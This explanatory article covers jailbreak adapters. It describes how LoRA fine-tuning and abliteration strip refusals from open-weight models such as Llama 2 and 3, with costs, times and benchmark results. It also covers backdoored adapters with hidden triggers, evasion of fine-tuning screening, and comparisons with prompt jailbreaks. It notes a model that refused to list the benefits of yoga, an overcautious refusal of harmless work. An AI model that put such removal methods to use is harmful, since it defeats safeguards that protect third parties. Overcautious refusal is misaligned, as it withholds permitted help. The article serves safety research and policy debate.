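# Jailbreak adapters: small add-on files that remove an AI model's safeguards

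## What is a jailbreak adapter?

A jailbreak adapter is a small file of learned numbers that makes a published AI language model stop refusing harmful requests. The user loads it alongside the model's original files, which stay unchanged. The adapter contains only the adjustments to the model's own numbers. Once one person has trained an adapter, anyone with a copy of the same model can use it without training anything.

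The name comes from Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024), a short paper from Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of AI systems. Its main finding was that one person with a single graphics processor could undo Meta's safety work on Llama 3, the family of language models Meta had released that spring, in minutes. Volkov also briefly raised the possibility that an attacker could then distribute a file of less than 100 MB "that anyone can append to their Llama copy to strip its guardrails instantly". All three methods he tried allow such files, he wrote. This matters because only the person who makes the file needs the skill and hardware to remove the safeguards.

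### What there is to remove

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Meta's Llama 3 came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Many commercial models run only on their owners' servers, so customers never hold the weights, but Meta published Llama 3's. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model like this, and the developer cannot then monitor, correct or recall the copies.

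Developers build such a model in stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text gives it knowledge and fluency, but no consistent habit of refusing requests. Later training turns it into an assistant, and one part of this, safety training, teaches it to refuse requests such as those for help with a crime. Meta hires hundreds of human assessors for this stage, according to Volkov. The model stores this learned behaviour in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Developers also publish separate filtering programs, but a person who runs the model at home decides whether to use them.

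Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a games studio on dialogue. Developers who publish weights generally welcome this. Safety training is also a kind of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can undo it.

The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Researchers often use it for the raw pretrained network. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates what safety training did to a model by comparing the safety-trained version with its "base checkpoint". On Hugging Face, a model hub (a website where people upload and download models), the base model is whatever model an uploaded file derives from. The example base model in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, Zephyr 7B Beta, had already been through chat training. The hub's meaning is more useful for jailbreak adapters,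 because the base model is the one the adapter attaches to. This is normally the developer's safety-trained release, since a raw pretrained network has no trained refusals to remove. An adapter would also have little to remove from a released model without safety fine-tuning, and Volkov judged in 2024 that most open-weight models had none, giving GPT-J and Mistral 7B as prominent examples.

### Storing a change in two thin matrices

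The original form of fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, and it produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources and has since become the most common kind of adapter.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. At each step the model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix W to get a new list. Fine-tuning adds to W some change of the same dimensions. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful part of this change is much simpler than its size suggests, and they forced it to be the product of two thin matrices:

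W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. During training, W stays frozen and only B and A change. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter does nothing at first. For an input x, the model computes Wx + BAx, the original output plus a correction. In practice, a constant in front of BA sets the strength of the correction. The correction is always a mixture of the r columns of B, so an adapter of rank 8 can push the output of a given matrix in at most eight independent directions.

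*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, which is 1/256 as many. For a square matrix the fraction is always 2r/d, so at a given rank it shrinks as the model gets wider.

Leaving many of the matrices unchanged shrinks the file further. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to just two types of matrix, which reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB, a factor of about 10,000. On the models they tested, LoRA still did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

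GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, or two bytes per weight. At the same rate, the smaller Llama 3 model takes up about 16 GB and the larger one 140 GB, which is 160 and 1,400 times the size of Volkov's 100 MB adapter. Many people run quantised copies, which store each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Even at a quarter of their original size, the two models take up about 4 GB and 35 GB, or 40 and 350 times as much as the adapter.

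A size of 100 MB is not unusual for such a file. An example in Hugging Face's documentation is 6.3 MB, for a model with 350 million parameters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers who want to specialise the language model on Apple's devices, puts each adapter at about 160 MB, as much as a minute or two of phone video.

### Loading, combining and merging

A LoRA adapter usually consists of two files. One holds the numbers in A and B, and the other is a short configuration file that names the base model. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, the software looks up that name, loads the model, and adds the adapter to it.

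From then on, a user can attach several adapters at once, switch between them, disable them all to get the plain base model back, or delete one. With a jailbreak adapter, the same copy of a model can therefore refuse a request in one session and answer it in the next. Inspecting the base model's files does not reveal the adapter. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, points out that anyone can verify a published base model by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash still matches when an adapter is running on top of the model.

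Users can also combine adapters. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide describes how to merge several adapters into one, with a chosen weighting for each, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on mixing "LoRA plugins" so that a model performs well across tasks. Someone could in principle combine an adapter that removes refusals with another that adds a language or a writing style, though the merged adapter may not fully preserve both effects.

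Merging combines the adapter and the model into one. The software computes W + BA once for every matrix the adapter modifies and saves the result as an ordinary, standalone model. The merged model runs as fast as the original and needs no special support, so people who want to use a modification every day often prefer it. But it loses the adapter's main advantage, its small size, because a merged 70-billion-parameter model is again 140 GB. The same modification can therefore be distributed publicly as a tiny adapter or as a whole modified model.

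An unmerged adapter, on the other hand, cannot produce text without the base model. Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that running the 35 MB version of GPT-3 still requires the 350 GB original. Adapters save storage when people keep many of them for one model. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB as separate full models. Because it needs the base model, a jailbreak adapter doesn't help someone who can only use a model through a company's website.

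An adapter is also specific to the model it was trained on. BA must have the same number of rows and columns as W, and the matrices in the two sizes of Llama 3 have different dimensions, so an adapter for one will not load onto the other. Even when the dimensions match, training has fitted B and A to the particular numbers in W, so adding BA to different numbers has a different effect or no useful one. But a lightly fine-tuned version of a model keeps the same dimensions and nearly all of the same numbers, so the original model's adapter may well work on it to some degree.

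App developers have had this problem with harmless adapters, because Apple required them to train a new one for each version of its system model. A developer who asked on Apple's forum, in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, for tools to match the next operating system was told that Apple would no longer support adapters as of OS 27. The maker of a jailbreak adapter also has to retrain it for every new release of a model. How much this deters them depends on the cost of training, which Volkov put at under three dollars even for the larger Llama 3.

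### Why so small a change can be enough

The arithmetic explains the size of the file, but not why a few directions per matrix are enough to undo a behaviour that took hundreds of assessors to instil. Part of the reason is probably that a jailbreak adapter needs to add very little knowledge, because the model still has what it learned in pretraining. The adapter has to change the model's choice between answering and declining, and research in 2024 found that this choice has a surprisingly simple form inside the model.

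Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As a model processes a request, each layer passes the next a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in that space that refusal depended on. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a version of Gemma declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The team also made the suppression permanent with a rank-one change to the weights, the lowest rank a change can have, and reported minimal effect on the models' other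 abilities.

That change worked better on some models than on others. Arditi and colleagues ran the altered Qwen and Llama 2 models on a standard set of 159 harmful requests and had a classifier judge the replies. With the developers' default instructions, the Qwen models answered 78% to 84% of the requests, while the Llama 2 models answered only 4% to 23%. Without those instructions, the Llama 2 figures rose to between 61% and 80%. So even in 2024 there was evidence that the single direction controlled much of a model's refusal behavior, but not all of it.

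Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of requests that a model might turn down. Some were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model could not do. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Suppressing the direction for harmful requests sharply reduced refusals of those requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind. The researchers conclude that the choice of direction mainly affects how a model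 refuses, and has much less effect on whether it refuses.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, summarises two other complications. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. The same year, Zhao and colleagues found separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

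Whether refusal depends on one direction or several makes little practical difference for a jailbreak adapter, because a rank-8 update can change several directions in each matrix and an adapter usually alters many matrices. A bigger weakness in the explanation is that Arditi and colleagues deliberately targeted a particular direction when they altered the weights, whereas training adjusts an adapter by trial and error and could produce the same behaviour in another way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) gives some reason to think that the two methods have overlapping effects, because standard fine-tuning in its experiments disturbed the internal structure that supports refusal, most of all in the middle and later layers. Low-dimensional refusal is therefore a plausible explanation of why small adapters work, but this evidence doesn't show what any given adapter does.

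### Hidden triggers and accidents

Some adapters make a model less safe but are not jailbreak adapters. An adapter with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, deceives the person who installs it. It does its advertised job until a certain phrase appears in the input, and then does what its maker wanted. As a test, Lelle built several backdoored adapters whose advertised job was to detect prompt injections, which are text that smuggles instructions into an AI system. They were right about 95% of the time on ordinary inputs, but the most thoroughly poisoned ones labeled every attack harmless if the trigger phrase came with it.

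Conditions favour this sort of deception. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, by Lelle's account, and people often install them after no more than a quick check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also notes that adapters get no institutional review, and describes how an attacker can fuse a backdoored adapter with a benign one and keep the functions of both. Someone who downloads a backdoored adapter is its victim, whereas someone who downloads a jailbreak adapter knows what it does and wants it for that reason, and any harm falls on other people. A warning label would therefore help protect people from backdoored adapters, but it would advertise jailbreak adapters to those who want them.

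Adapters can also weaken refusals unintentionally. RefusalGuard and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) both cite studies in which fine-tuning for ordinary purposes eroded a model's refusals. Small amounts of harmful material in the training data can do disproportionate damage. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues trained adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law. Across seven base models, models with these adapters complied with 69.8% of harmful test requests, compared with 1.4% when the researchers mixed safety examples into the same training data.

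Those numbers need some care because "base model" has two meanings. Arazzi and colleagues deliberately started from raw pretrained networks, so their 69.8% describes specialised models that had no safety training at any stage. The studies that RefusalGuard cites make a different claim, that training on medical or legal texts erased existing safety training, and the 69.8% is not evidence for it.

Someone who downloads a carelessly made medical adapter gets no warning that the refusals are missing. When tested with harmful requests, the adapter may look just like one made to remove them. The difference is the maker's purpose. The weights don't show this purpose, but the name and description on the download page may, if the maker was open about it.

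## How fully and how cheaply does a small update remove refusals?

Most of the early measurements come from a small group of researchers associated with Palisade, who worked on Meta's models in 2023 and 2024. Their first target was Llama 2-Chat. Meta had tested it with 2,000 adversarial prompts, and human raters found fewer safety violations in its replies than in ChatGPT's.

### Llama 2 for under $200

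Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing time. They estimate that Meta's original training of that model would have cost about $553,000 at the same hourly rate. They tested the result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. The original model refused 99% of them and the fine-tuned one refused 2%. When they let the fine-tuned model try each instruction up to three times, it refused none. They did not use LoRA or a similar shortcut, so they produced a whole modified model rather than an adapter.

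In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) made LoRA adapters for all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They used a single graphics processor and a budget of under $200, which covered renting the processor and generating training examples. With its adapter, the 70B model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions, or about 1%.

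Both teams found AdvBench repetitive, because 24 of its instructions were slight variations on one request. So they wrote RefusalBench, which has 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. The original 70B model refused 744 of these (95%), and the adapted one refused 5 (0.6%). Adding a category on copyright, which the training examples had not covered, raised the adapted model's refusal rate to 1.9%.

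The RefusalBench result is more trustworthy than the AdvBench one. The researchers searched the replies for stock refusal phrases on both benchmarks, but on RefusalBench a person also read all of the adapted model's replies, and the researchers reported the higher of the two refusal counts.

The adapter did not visibly reduce the model's general performance. The 70B model's score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

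Other groups reached similar conclusions in the same period, so the basic finding doesn't depend on Palisade's private training data. Gade and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to 98.5% and 99.5% of 200 test questions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported in a policy brief that ten harmful examples were enough to make Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT-3.5 respond to most harmful prompts.

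### Llama 3 in minutes

In July 2024, Volkov repeated the exercise on Llama 3 using the standard method of the time, LoRA on a quantised copy of the model. Removing the 8B version's refusals took 5 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor and cost less than $0.50. The 70B version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. On a free cloud service, the 8B version took half an hour.

The paper's summary gives shorter times for newer methods, one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. Volkov tried two of these methods. ReFT trains small corrections to the model's internal signals and leaves its weights unchanged. The other suppresses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, and needs no training. Volkov wrote that the newer methods cut computing time by a factor of three to five. This fits the smaller model, but the larger model's time fell from 45 minutes to 30,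 a factor of only 1.5.

He measured the effect with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often a classifier judged that the model had complied, before and after the LoRA training.

| Type of request | 8B original | 8B with LoRA | 70B original | 70B with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 4% | 96% | 7% | 96% |
| Cybercrime | 18% | 87% | 39% | 100% |
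| Harassment and bullying | 0% | 96% | 8% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 3% | 95% | 6% | 97% |
| Misinformation | 23% | 97% | 40% | 94% |
| General harm | 14% | 86% | 9% | 91% |
| Copyright | 27% | 17% | 33% | 32% |

The original 70B model already answered about two in five requests for help with cybercrime or misinformation, so in those categories the adapter removed a safeguard that often failed anyway. The change was much larger for requests about weapons and drugs.

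ReFT was somewhat less thorough on the 70B model, with 77% for general harm and 78% for misinformation. The directional method scored between 80% and 100% on that model in every category except copyright. Volkov got those scores by testing weights that Arditi's team had sent him. He ran the method himself only to estimate how long it takes, so no single run showed both its speed and its effect.

### What an attack success rate counts

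The percentages in the table are attack success rates. For N requests, the formula is:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ clf(cᵢ, bᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the model's reply to request i, and bᵢ is the forbidden behaviour that the request is meant to elicit. The classifier, clf, returns 1 if it labels the reply as matching the behaviour and 0 if not. The rate is the average of these values.

Volkov acknowledges that this measure credits any attempt to answer, whatever its quality, so a model that outputs gibberish could in principle score well. An attempt at malware counts even if the code doesn't compile. The copyright row uses a stricter rule that requires the model to reproduce the protected text correctly, and the adapter brought no improvement there. This result shows how much the scoring rule matters, but it doesn't show that the other answers were poor, because reciting a text depends on how much of it the model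 has memorised.

In the paper, Volkov wrote that the harmful answers "look reasonably good to the naked eye" and promised a proper measurement in the next version, planned for 12 August 2024. That version was to compare the modified model's answers directly with the original model's and rate them the way chess players are rated. The comparison does not seem to have appeared, and Palisade's web page for the paper links only to the original paper.

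The best human evidence on answer quality in the series is therefore the oldest. For BadLlama, Gade and colleagues had one evaluator score each RefusalBench reply as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). The original Llama 2-Chat scored close to zero because refusals counted as zero. BadLlama's averages lay between moderately and very helpful, and were higher in every category than those of the top-ranked "uncensored" Llama 2 model of the same size. This is decent evidence that the answers addressed the questions, but the researchers report no test of whether the instructions would have worked.

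The number of refusals counted depends on who or what judges the responses. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison of automatic judges with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Searching for stock phrases scored 0.37, WildGuard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.61, and language models trained specifically for the task scored about 0.81. In Young's own experiments, phrase counts and WildGuard differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, though the phrase counts were not too low on average. Errors of this size can't explain a drop in refusals from 95% to about 1%, but they could explain the difference between a model that refuses 1% of requests and one that refuses 3%.

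### What the price leaves out

The reported price fell by a factor of 80, from $200 in 2023 to $2.50 in 2024, but the two figures cover different things. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of generating their training examples. Volkov counted only the cost of renting the graphics processor, and he reused two private datasets from the Llama 2 work. Someone without such data would have to make or find it.

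The training time also excludes the human work. Volkov originally submitted the Llama 3 work as a project for an AI alignment course run by BlueDot, an education organisation, which gave participants four weeks. Four weeks of one capable person's time is still very little compared with Meta's safety effort, but the five-minute training run was only a small part of the work.

Volkov also described a longer trend, from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is an estimate, not the result of an experiment in removing safeguards. He took the 24 hours needed to fine-tune Alpaca, an early chat model with 7 billion parameters, and scaled them up to 65 billion parameters, which gives a little over 200 hours. He chose that size because the 65B model scored about as well on the MMLU benchmark as Llama 3 8B did later. So a good part of the fall comes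 from small models becoming more capable, and the rest from better fine-tuning methods.

Volkov concluded from the newer methods that a further reduction of 2 to 10 times "should be possible in 2025". Nobody seems to have tested this by removing refusals from the same model, on the same hardware, to the same standard. The reduction would hardly matter to an attacker, who could save at most $2.25 on the 70B model. The more important change since 2024 is probably that removing refusals takes less skill. Young notes that fully automated tools are now public for abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly without further training.

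### Newer models

Palisade Research extended its series with *Badllama-3.1-405B*, a modified version of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 model, but the download page has no test results.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned four models. One was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made it by adapting a 70B Llama using its own R1 model. The other three were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team fine-tuned through their owners' customisation services. The team scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which measures how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

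The attack combined fine-tuning with a prompt jailbreak, so these figures probably overstate what an adapter would do alone. Still, the DeepSeek model's ability to reason at length about a request did not reliably protect it. The model also did not refuse any one type of request every time. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, it gave seven answers even to the question it refused most often.

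*TamperBench* (2026), which subjects models to many kinds of tampering, compares small and large updates more directly. Harmful fine-tuning of all the weights produced an average harmfulness score of 0.82, and harmful LoRA fine-tuning 0.81. The models included recent ones from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 family, in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At least at these sizes, restricting the change to thin matrices barely weakened the attack.

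The developer of one method reported that older models lose their refusals easily, while the latest generation often resists the usual form of abliteration, which removes a refusal direction. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He gave every model the same search budget, used several direction-based methods and one that optimises a low-rank update, and counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

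The results varied widely between model families. After direction-based removal, the newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. After the low-rank method, they kept between 26 points less and 34 points more. Only the newer OLMo model's increase under the direction-based methods was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The newer Gemma model looked more resistant to those methods because of a set of requests for malicious code, but on the public test sets it was less resistant than its predecessor.

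In his experiment, Young measured the refusals left after a fixed number of attempts, and an attacker who keeps trying may get further. He also ran the low-rank method only once on each model, and none of his methods was ordinary LoRA training on examples. His results are good evidence that some newer releases are harder to abliterate under equal conditions, but they are no evidence that a trained adapter would fail on them.

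### Does removal make a model less capable?

Lermen and colleagues saw no loss on their two tests. Volkov reported minimal degradation overall, but his detailed tables show some larger drops on a shortened version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 76% to 68% with LoRA, 70% with ReFT and 71% with the directional method. The 70B model's score fell from 92% to 87% with LoRA and 84% with ReFT, but did not fall with the directional method. Scores on the other five tests changed by only a few points, and some rose.

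Mathematics scores could plausibly fall even when other scores hold steady. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that GSM8K problems take several steps, so a small disturbance early on can lead to a wrong final answer. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Volkov used approximate, shortened tests, but the direction was the same in five of his six comparisons.

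*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters before and after suppression of the refusal direction. The largest fall was 2.1 points, in Qwen3-32B, and four of the models improved slightly. But each model had only enough room to name a letter from A to D, so the scores show that its knowledge survived, but not whether it still reasons well over several pages.

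Murphy and colleagues found an extreme case in one modified version of the DeepSeek model, which scored over 93% on StrongREJECT and refused only 1.7% of requests. Those scores were better than those of the version they chose to report, but when they read the higher-scoring version's answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning entirely and that its answers were much worse. The reported version usually gave detailed replies, some with reasoning, so the damage was avoidable.

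Removing refusals also makes a model more willing without necessarily making it more skilled. It gives a user access to what the model could already do, which may not be much if the model is weak. Young cites an experiment in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, modified code-writing models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

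### The dispute over publishing

When the two Llama 2 teams announced their results on an online forum in 2023, they withheld the weights, the training data and the exact method. Lermen and colleagues worried that someone might misuse the model or copy the work. Gade said he had tried to reveal only that removal was possible and what it cost. The teams still published because developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the model's safety training in detail but did not discuss the possibility that someone would remove it by fine-tuning.

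Some forum members thought even this was too much. One had found the same weakness in private projects but kept quiet, believing that nobody should publicise a safety problem without a solution. Another member's team planned to take its findings privately to politicians. The researchers replied that someone first had to show that LoRA could undo safety training.

Another critic thought the experiments were unfair to Meta, which had also published the pretrained versions of Llama 2, without safety training. The critic inferred that Meta wasn't trying to stop skilled users from building a model that never refuses, and that the chat version's refusals were meant to give ordinary users a well-behaved assistant. Gade replied that Meta had withheld a 34-billion-parameter version because it didn't meet the company's safety standards. The critic took this as further evidence that Meta cared about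 how the model behaved before anyone modified it.

The critic is probably right about what Meta intended, but that matters more for assigning blame than for judging risk. The raw model is also a worse starting point for misuse. Gade found BadLlama more helpful to talk to than the "uncensored" model his team compared it with, which was made from the raw version, and the evaluator's ratings support his view.

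Other commenters doubted that there was much danger to reveal, since they thought a model of that time could do little more than repeat what a web search would find. Lermen and colleagues partly agreed, writing that current models had limited scope for misuse, but they based their case on the more capable models that would follow.

Withholding the details probably didn't protect anyone for long. Gade and colleagues noted that other people had already published "uncensored" versions of Llama 2, and Volkov counted 20 days before someone publicly released a high-quality safety-removed version of Llama 3 70B. The published result did have a use in safety testing. Gade suggested that evaluators remove a model's refusals before testing for dangerous abilities, because otherwise they cannot tell a refusal from a lack of ability. FAR.AI has since released software for this purpose, *A Toolkit for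 Estimating the Safety-Gap*.

Palisade Research later moved from withholding its weights to restricting access to them. Its Hugging Face page for *Badllama-3.1-8B* lists a separate LoRA adapter and merged versions of the model, with a warning that they have had minimal testing. Anyone can see the page, but researchers who want the files must email the authors, who don't review requests made through the site. The same terms apply to the 405B model, whose main download is an adapter.

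## How does a jailbreak adapter differ from a prompt jailbreak?

A prompt jailbreak is wording that gets a harmful answer from a model whose weights are unchanged. It may use role play, disguise the request in a cipher, or add strings of text found by a computer search. The model keeps its safety training, so the wording has to get around it again in every conversation. A jailbreak adapter removes the model's safeguards, so while it is loaded the user can make harmful requests in plain words.

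People use prompt jailbreaks both on hosted models, which stay on their owners' servers, and on open-weight models running on their own machines. An adapter works only on a downloaded model. Comparisons of the two often confuse how someone gets past the safeguards with where the model runs, so the table gives prompt jailbreaks two columns, one for each setting.

| | Prompt jailbreak on a hosted model | Prompt jailbreak on a downloaded model | Jailbreak adapter |
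|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account | The weights and a machine to run them | The weights, a machine and the adapter file |
| Maker's skill | Anything from trial and error to automated search | The same, but with no separate filter to beat | Fine-tuning, and finding or writing training examples |
| User's skill | Pasting text that someone has shared | Running a model and pasting text | Running a model and loading a file |
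| New wording for each request? | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Persistence | Until the provider blocks it | As long as the user keeps the model | As long as the user keeps the model and the file |
| Effect on answer quality | From almost none to severe | From almost none to severe | Usually small, with some loss in mathematics |
| Visible to the developer? | Yes, the provider handles every request | No | Only the download page, if it is public |
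| Can the developer repair the hole? | Yes, for all users at once | Only in later releases | Only in later releases, if at all |

### Who can see it and who can fix it

A provider's servers receive every request and produce every reply, so the company can scan both, block any that look dangerous, and ban the account responsible. When it improves the model or the filter, every customer gets the new version with their next request.

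Providers also look for jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 28 of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Others came from testers at the British and American government AI institutes, or from published research.

The team tried these jailbreaks on three Claude models that Anthropic protects with a classifier, a separate program that reads each exchange and can block it. The test was small, with only 25 harmful biology requests. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. A few disguised the request well enough to get through often, but the model lost 10% to 14% of its accuracy on ordinary test questions with the best of these, and about a third with others. One attack, found by an automated search,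 got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. So a provider's defences stop most known prompts but not the best one, though Anthropic can at least retrain its classifier against an attack it has seen.

None of this helps with a downloaded model, because the developer can't monitor or correct the copies, whether they are jailbroken with a prompt or an adapter. Adapters are worrying because their use is private and permanent, and both of these result from releasing the weights.

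Developers of open-weight models can still fix prompt jailbreaks in their next release. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that two versions of an automated attack worked well on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against it. But a new release doesn't change copies of an older open-weight model, so people who have one can keep using the prompts or adapter that worked on it, although the older model becomes less attractive as better ones appear.

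Attackers who use an adapter are limited to models whose weights are public. If the best hosted models are much more capable than the best open-weight ones, a determined attacker may prefer to look for a prompt that works on a hosted model, despite the risk of being noticed. Attackers have less reason to take that risk when the gap in capability is smaller.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the customer never receives an adapter. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads examples and gets back the name of a customised model. The provider keeps the new weights, so it can test them or switch them off, and customers can't pass them around. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. The first scans the examples for harmful content before training,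 and the second holds simulated conversations with the finished model. Failing either check stops the process. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, got past such screening on commercial models and mostly preserved the models' general abilities. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027.

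### What sharing saves

An adapter's maker pays for the removal once, however many people use the file. Let F be the maker's cost, n the number of users, and u what each user spends on running the model. The cost per user is then:

F/n + u

Volkov put the computing cost for the larger Llama 3 at under $2.50, or less than a quarter of a cent each if 1,000 people use the file. That figure leaves out the training examples and the maker's time, but these also add little per user once enough people share the file. If they came to $10,000, they would add about $10 per user for 1,000 users and 10 cents per user for 100,000.

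The other part of the cost, u, doesn't shrink. Buying or renting a machine that can run the larger Llama 3 soon costs more than $2.50, so sharing saves each user almost no money. A thousand people who each removed the refusals themselves would spend at most $2,500 in total on computing.

An adapter mainly reduces the skill a user needs, since only its maker has to know how to fine-tune a model and where to get suitable examples. Lermen and colleagues compare adding an adapter to adding a plugin to software. The user still needs a running model, which is harder to set up than opening a chatbot's website, but people who use open-weight models at home have already done this.

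Prompt jailbreaks are even easier to share, since they are only text. Each of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues studied is a template that works with any question, so using one doesn't take much skill either. On a hosted service, though, a widely used template probably stops working sooner, because each use gives the provider another chance to notice it. An adapter works equally well however many people use it.

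### Do prompt jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Some prompt jailbreaks get a model to answer but make the answer much worse. Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

They built StrongREJECT, the benchmark that FAR.AI later used, to catch such cases. A language model rates each reply, and the ratings combine as follows:

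score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that agrees to help but is neither specific nor convincing.

A low score could still mean either that the model was unwilling to answer or that the jailbreak's wording had confused it. To separate the two, the team tried 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral that was trained not to refuse. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any change in its scores had to come from the wording. The methods that best overcame refusals in three ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's marks on 171 harmless exam questions.

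These experiments didn't compare prompts with changes to the weights. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, did, using questions with known answers. They taught Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. One of the eight was fine-tuning the model to answer again. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

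JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model got right before the team taught it to refuse. JailUtil is the share it got right after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered, so refusals don't lower a method's score.

Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, but some prompt jailbreaks reduced it severely. The worst was PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR cut the 70B model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. On biology questions, PAIR and fine-tuning got the model to answer about equally often, but they had very different effects on accuracy.

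A prompt jailbreak can preserve a model's accuracy and still be unreliable. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a very long prompt with sample conversations, preserved accuracy about as well as fine-tuning, but in one test it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

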